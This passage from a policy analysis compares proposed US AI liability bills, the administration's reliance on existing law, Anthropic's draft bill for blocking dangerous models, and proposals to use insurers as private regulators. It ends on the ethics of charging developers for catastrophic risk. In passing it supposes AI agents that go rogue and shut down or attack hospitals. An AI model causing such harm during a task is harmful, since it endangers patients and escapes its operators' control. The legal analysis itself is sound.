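| Harms covered | Harm from AI products, with no minimum size | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or major disruption of critical infrastructure | Hacking |
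| Remedies | Civil suits by injured people and attorneys general | Compensation for victims and civil penalties | Civil and criminal liability, and suits by attorneys general to block violations |
| Insurance duty | None in the sponsors' summary | None in the institute's summary | None announced |
| Latest status | Introduced in 2025, not passed | Published in July 2026 | Announced in October 2026, not passed |

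Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft of a fourth proposal, the CLAIM Act, on October 7, 2026. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that it would clarify developers' liability for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate plan for catastrophic AI risks, according to Grande's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (2026). A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn had released in March would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers, including for reputational damage, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026).

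The Future of Life Institute's model bill has almost the same thresholds as the Illinois shield but the opposite effect. Victims could hold a developer liable for $1.1 billion of damage without proving fault, but would have to rely on existing law for $900 million. All frontier developers involved in making the model would share liability, and those that released a model for download would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. But developers are most likely to run out of money when losses are this large, so without insurance or a fund, the bill would give victims of the largest disasters a stronger claim against a company that might be bankrupt.

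Under the AI LEAD Act, if the developer is insolvent or outside the reach of American courts, victims could sue the business that used the AI system for what the developer owed. A hospital might have to pay for a defect it could not have found. The Future of Life Institute's proposal would exempt such businesses and void contracts that make them cover a developer's liability. The AI LEAD Act would make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable. According to Dickinson Wright, one large AI provider's updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

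MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley has said the principle "if you break it, you pay for it" should apply to AI companies. His bill with Murphy is narrower, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing under it, even if its agent shut down a hospital.

### The administration relies on existing law

President Trump has rejected new AI safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, consider existing liability law more effective than new rules. Trump said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

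On October 9, 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy "any and all harm." It warned of unspecified consequences for companies that did not.

Legal experts told Eastland that current product liability and cybersecurity laws may be too weak for this purpose. Few precedents define how careful a developer must be or who pays when an AI agent causes damage. Both the developer and the user influence what an agent does, so each can blame the other. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, said it is unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm.

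Supporters of the administration's position can point out that courts adapt old rules to new technology, and that a lawsuit depends on what happened instead of a regulator's forecast. But lawsuits work only for harms that leave a functioning court and a solvent defendant. Administration officials and Weil agree that liability should be central to AI safety, but the officials want to keep the law that Weil thinks fails in the worst cases. Before *Duke Power*, Congress had at least required insurance and arranged a fund for victims, neither of which existing AI law provides.

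### Anthropic's draft: a judge can block a model

Anthropic confirmed on October 16, 2026, that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government, with a judge's approval, block an AI model's release or use if there was an imminent risk that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The bill would also require developers of the most powerful models to test them, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security.

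The word "imminent" could exclude the kind of danger Weil wants to price. A 0.01 percent yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss has an expected cost of $1 billion a year, but a judge might reasonably decide that such an unlikely loss was not imminent. The draft would work best when tests or an earlier incident had revealed a specific danger, such as an AI agent about to attack hospitals.

The draft would also override certain state laws, including some in California. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep their full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House. Anthropic would be subject to its own proposal, so it has an interest in rules it finds acceptable. At the time, Congress had not passed a federal AI law and was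 out of session until after the November elections.

### What insurers could add

In a December 2025 paper, Trout compared insurers' records as private regulators and concluded that insurers could make frontier AI safer, but probably will not without a law. He argues that developers take too little care because they are racing for market share, the safety research that one developer pays for also benefits its competitors, and many young companies are overconfident. An insurer that covered the whole industry would gain from research that no single developer wants to fund.

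Trout recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks and only from the few companies that build the most advanced models. He thinks a broad requirement with low coverage would be worse. He prefers a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers, like the one that covers damage to American nuclear plants. He finds that insurance works best when victims don't have to prove fault or when only one party is liable, because insurers then have more reason to reduce accidents and less reason to argue about blame.

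He would also ban pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. If Google satisfied the requirement by buying a policy from its own subsidiary, no outsider would have checked its models. He expects that without the ban, the largest companies would insure themselves while smaller ones would pay very high premiums or go without coverage.

Trout (2026) adds in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers can test an AI system by attacking it, which is much cheaper than testing how a reactor fails. Insurers also don't have to judge every model correctly, because a premium that rises with the size of a company and the use of its products still discourages reckless growth. But such a premium gives a developer little reason to choose a safer model over a more dangerous one of the same size.

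Trout also describes insurers that reduced liability without reducing harm. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, because the findings could be used as evidence of negligence. Ramakrishnan fears the same incentive to avoid knowledge. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI coverage in a way that makes companies safer. Trout agrees with them that the market needs help from public policy.

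A mutual insurer could not pay for a catastrophe that ruined several of its members. Its main value would be inspecting members and refusing to cover dangerous models. Trout suggests that if developers will not form one, the government should require coverage and make insurers offer it through a joint company.

### Does a duty to pay amount to permission?

Weil told Filan that he wants developers to be as cautious as if they owned the world and would lose its whole value by destroying it. If a model had a one in a million chance of causing extinction, he would want the company to wait for better safety tools. On this view, a legislature that requires developers to pay for the risk does not accept it on the public's behalf. It neither declares the danger tolerable nor makes other people pay for it, and a company that cannot justify the cost has to stop.

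The opposing view is that charging developers for a risk permits them to impose it. In a 1972 article, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways to protect what people have. Under a property rule, nobody may take your house unless you agree to sell it. Under a liability rule, someone may destroy it without your consent if they pay what a court decides it was worth. Weil's plan applies a liability rule to people's lives. A rich enough developer could run the risk over everyone's objections, and if the catastrophe happened, its victims would not be the people who had received the money.

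Whether liability keeps the public from bearing the risk of AI seems to depend on whether payment is possible. If a developer can pay for all the harm and money can repair most of it, a legislature that holds the developer liable has refused to make the public bear the cost. Money can't repair deaths, though, and for a loss of $10 trillion or the end of humanity, making developers pay in advance can only make the disaster less likely. The public still bears the remaining risk, so a legislature that relies on liability alone has accepted that risk on the public's behalf. It has accepted less risk than it would by shielding developers from liability or by keeping current law, which lets them proceed without paying for the largest risks.

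The five tests for accepting a risk on the public's behalf give a mixed result. Weil's plan could produce a more informed decision, because trials would make experts defend their risk estimates in public. But the trials would happen only after an AI system had been released and had caused an accident, and the threat of damages might discourage earlier testing. An insurer would have to estimate the risk in advance, but it might keep the estimate secret unless the law required it to publish.

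None of the proposals fully meets the test of authority over the people exposed, for the same reason that shields and backstops don't. Under Weil's plan, a jury in one state might even set the dollar value of a risk to people in every country.

Liability also gives the public no chance to refuse the risk, since people can sue only after someone has been hurt. Anthropic's draft comes closer to offering that chance, because elected officials could ask a judge to stop a release or withdraw a model already in use. Neither approach could recall downloaded copies, but the five-year liability in the Future of Life Institute's model bill would make a developer think harder before allowing downloads.

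Weil's plan would give victims of small accidents very large awards but leave nothing for victims of the catastrophe. A developer might pay $100 billion to a few hundred patients and go bankrupt years before a different model caused a disaster. Putting most of each award into a reserve for later victims would partly solve this, as long as the disaster left people and institutions able to use the money.

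Weil relies on the insurer as an independent check. Trout's ban on captive insurers would prevent a developer from using its own subsidiary as that check. But even an independent insurer, like the nuclear insurance pool, would have little financial reason to reduce losses above its policy limit. The judge in Anthropic's draft would not be influenced by a policy limit, but could act only once the danger was imminent.
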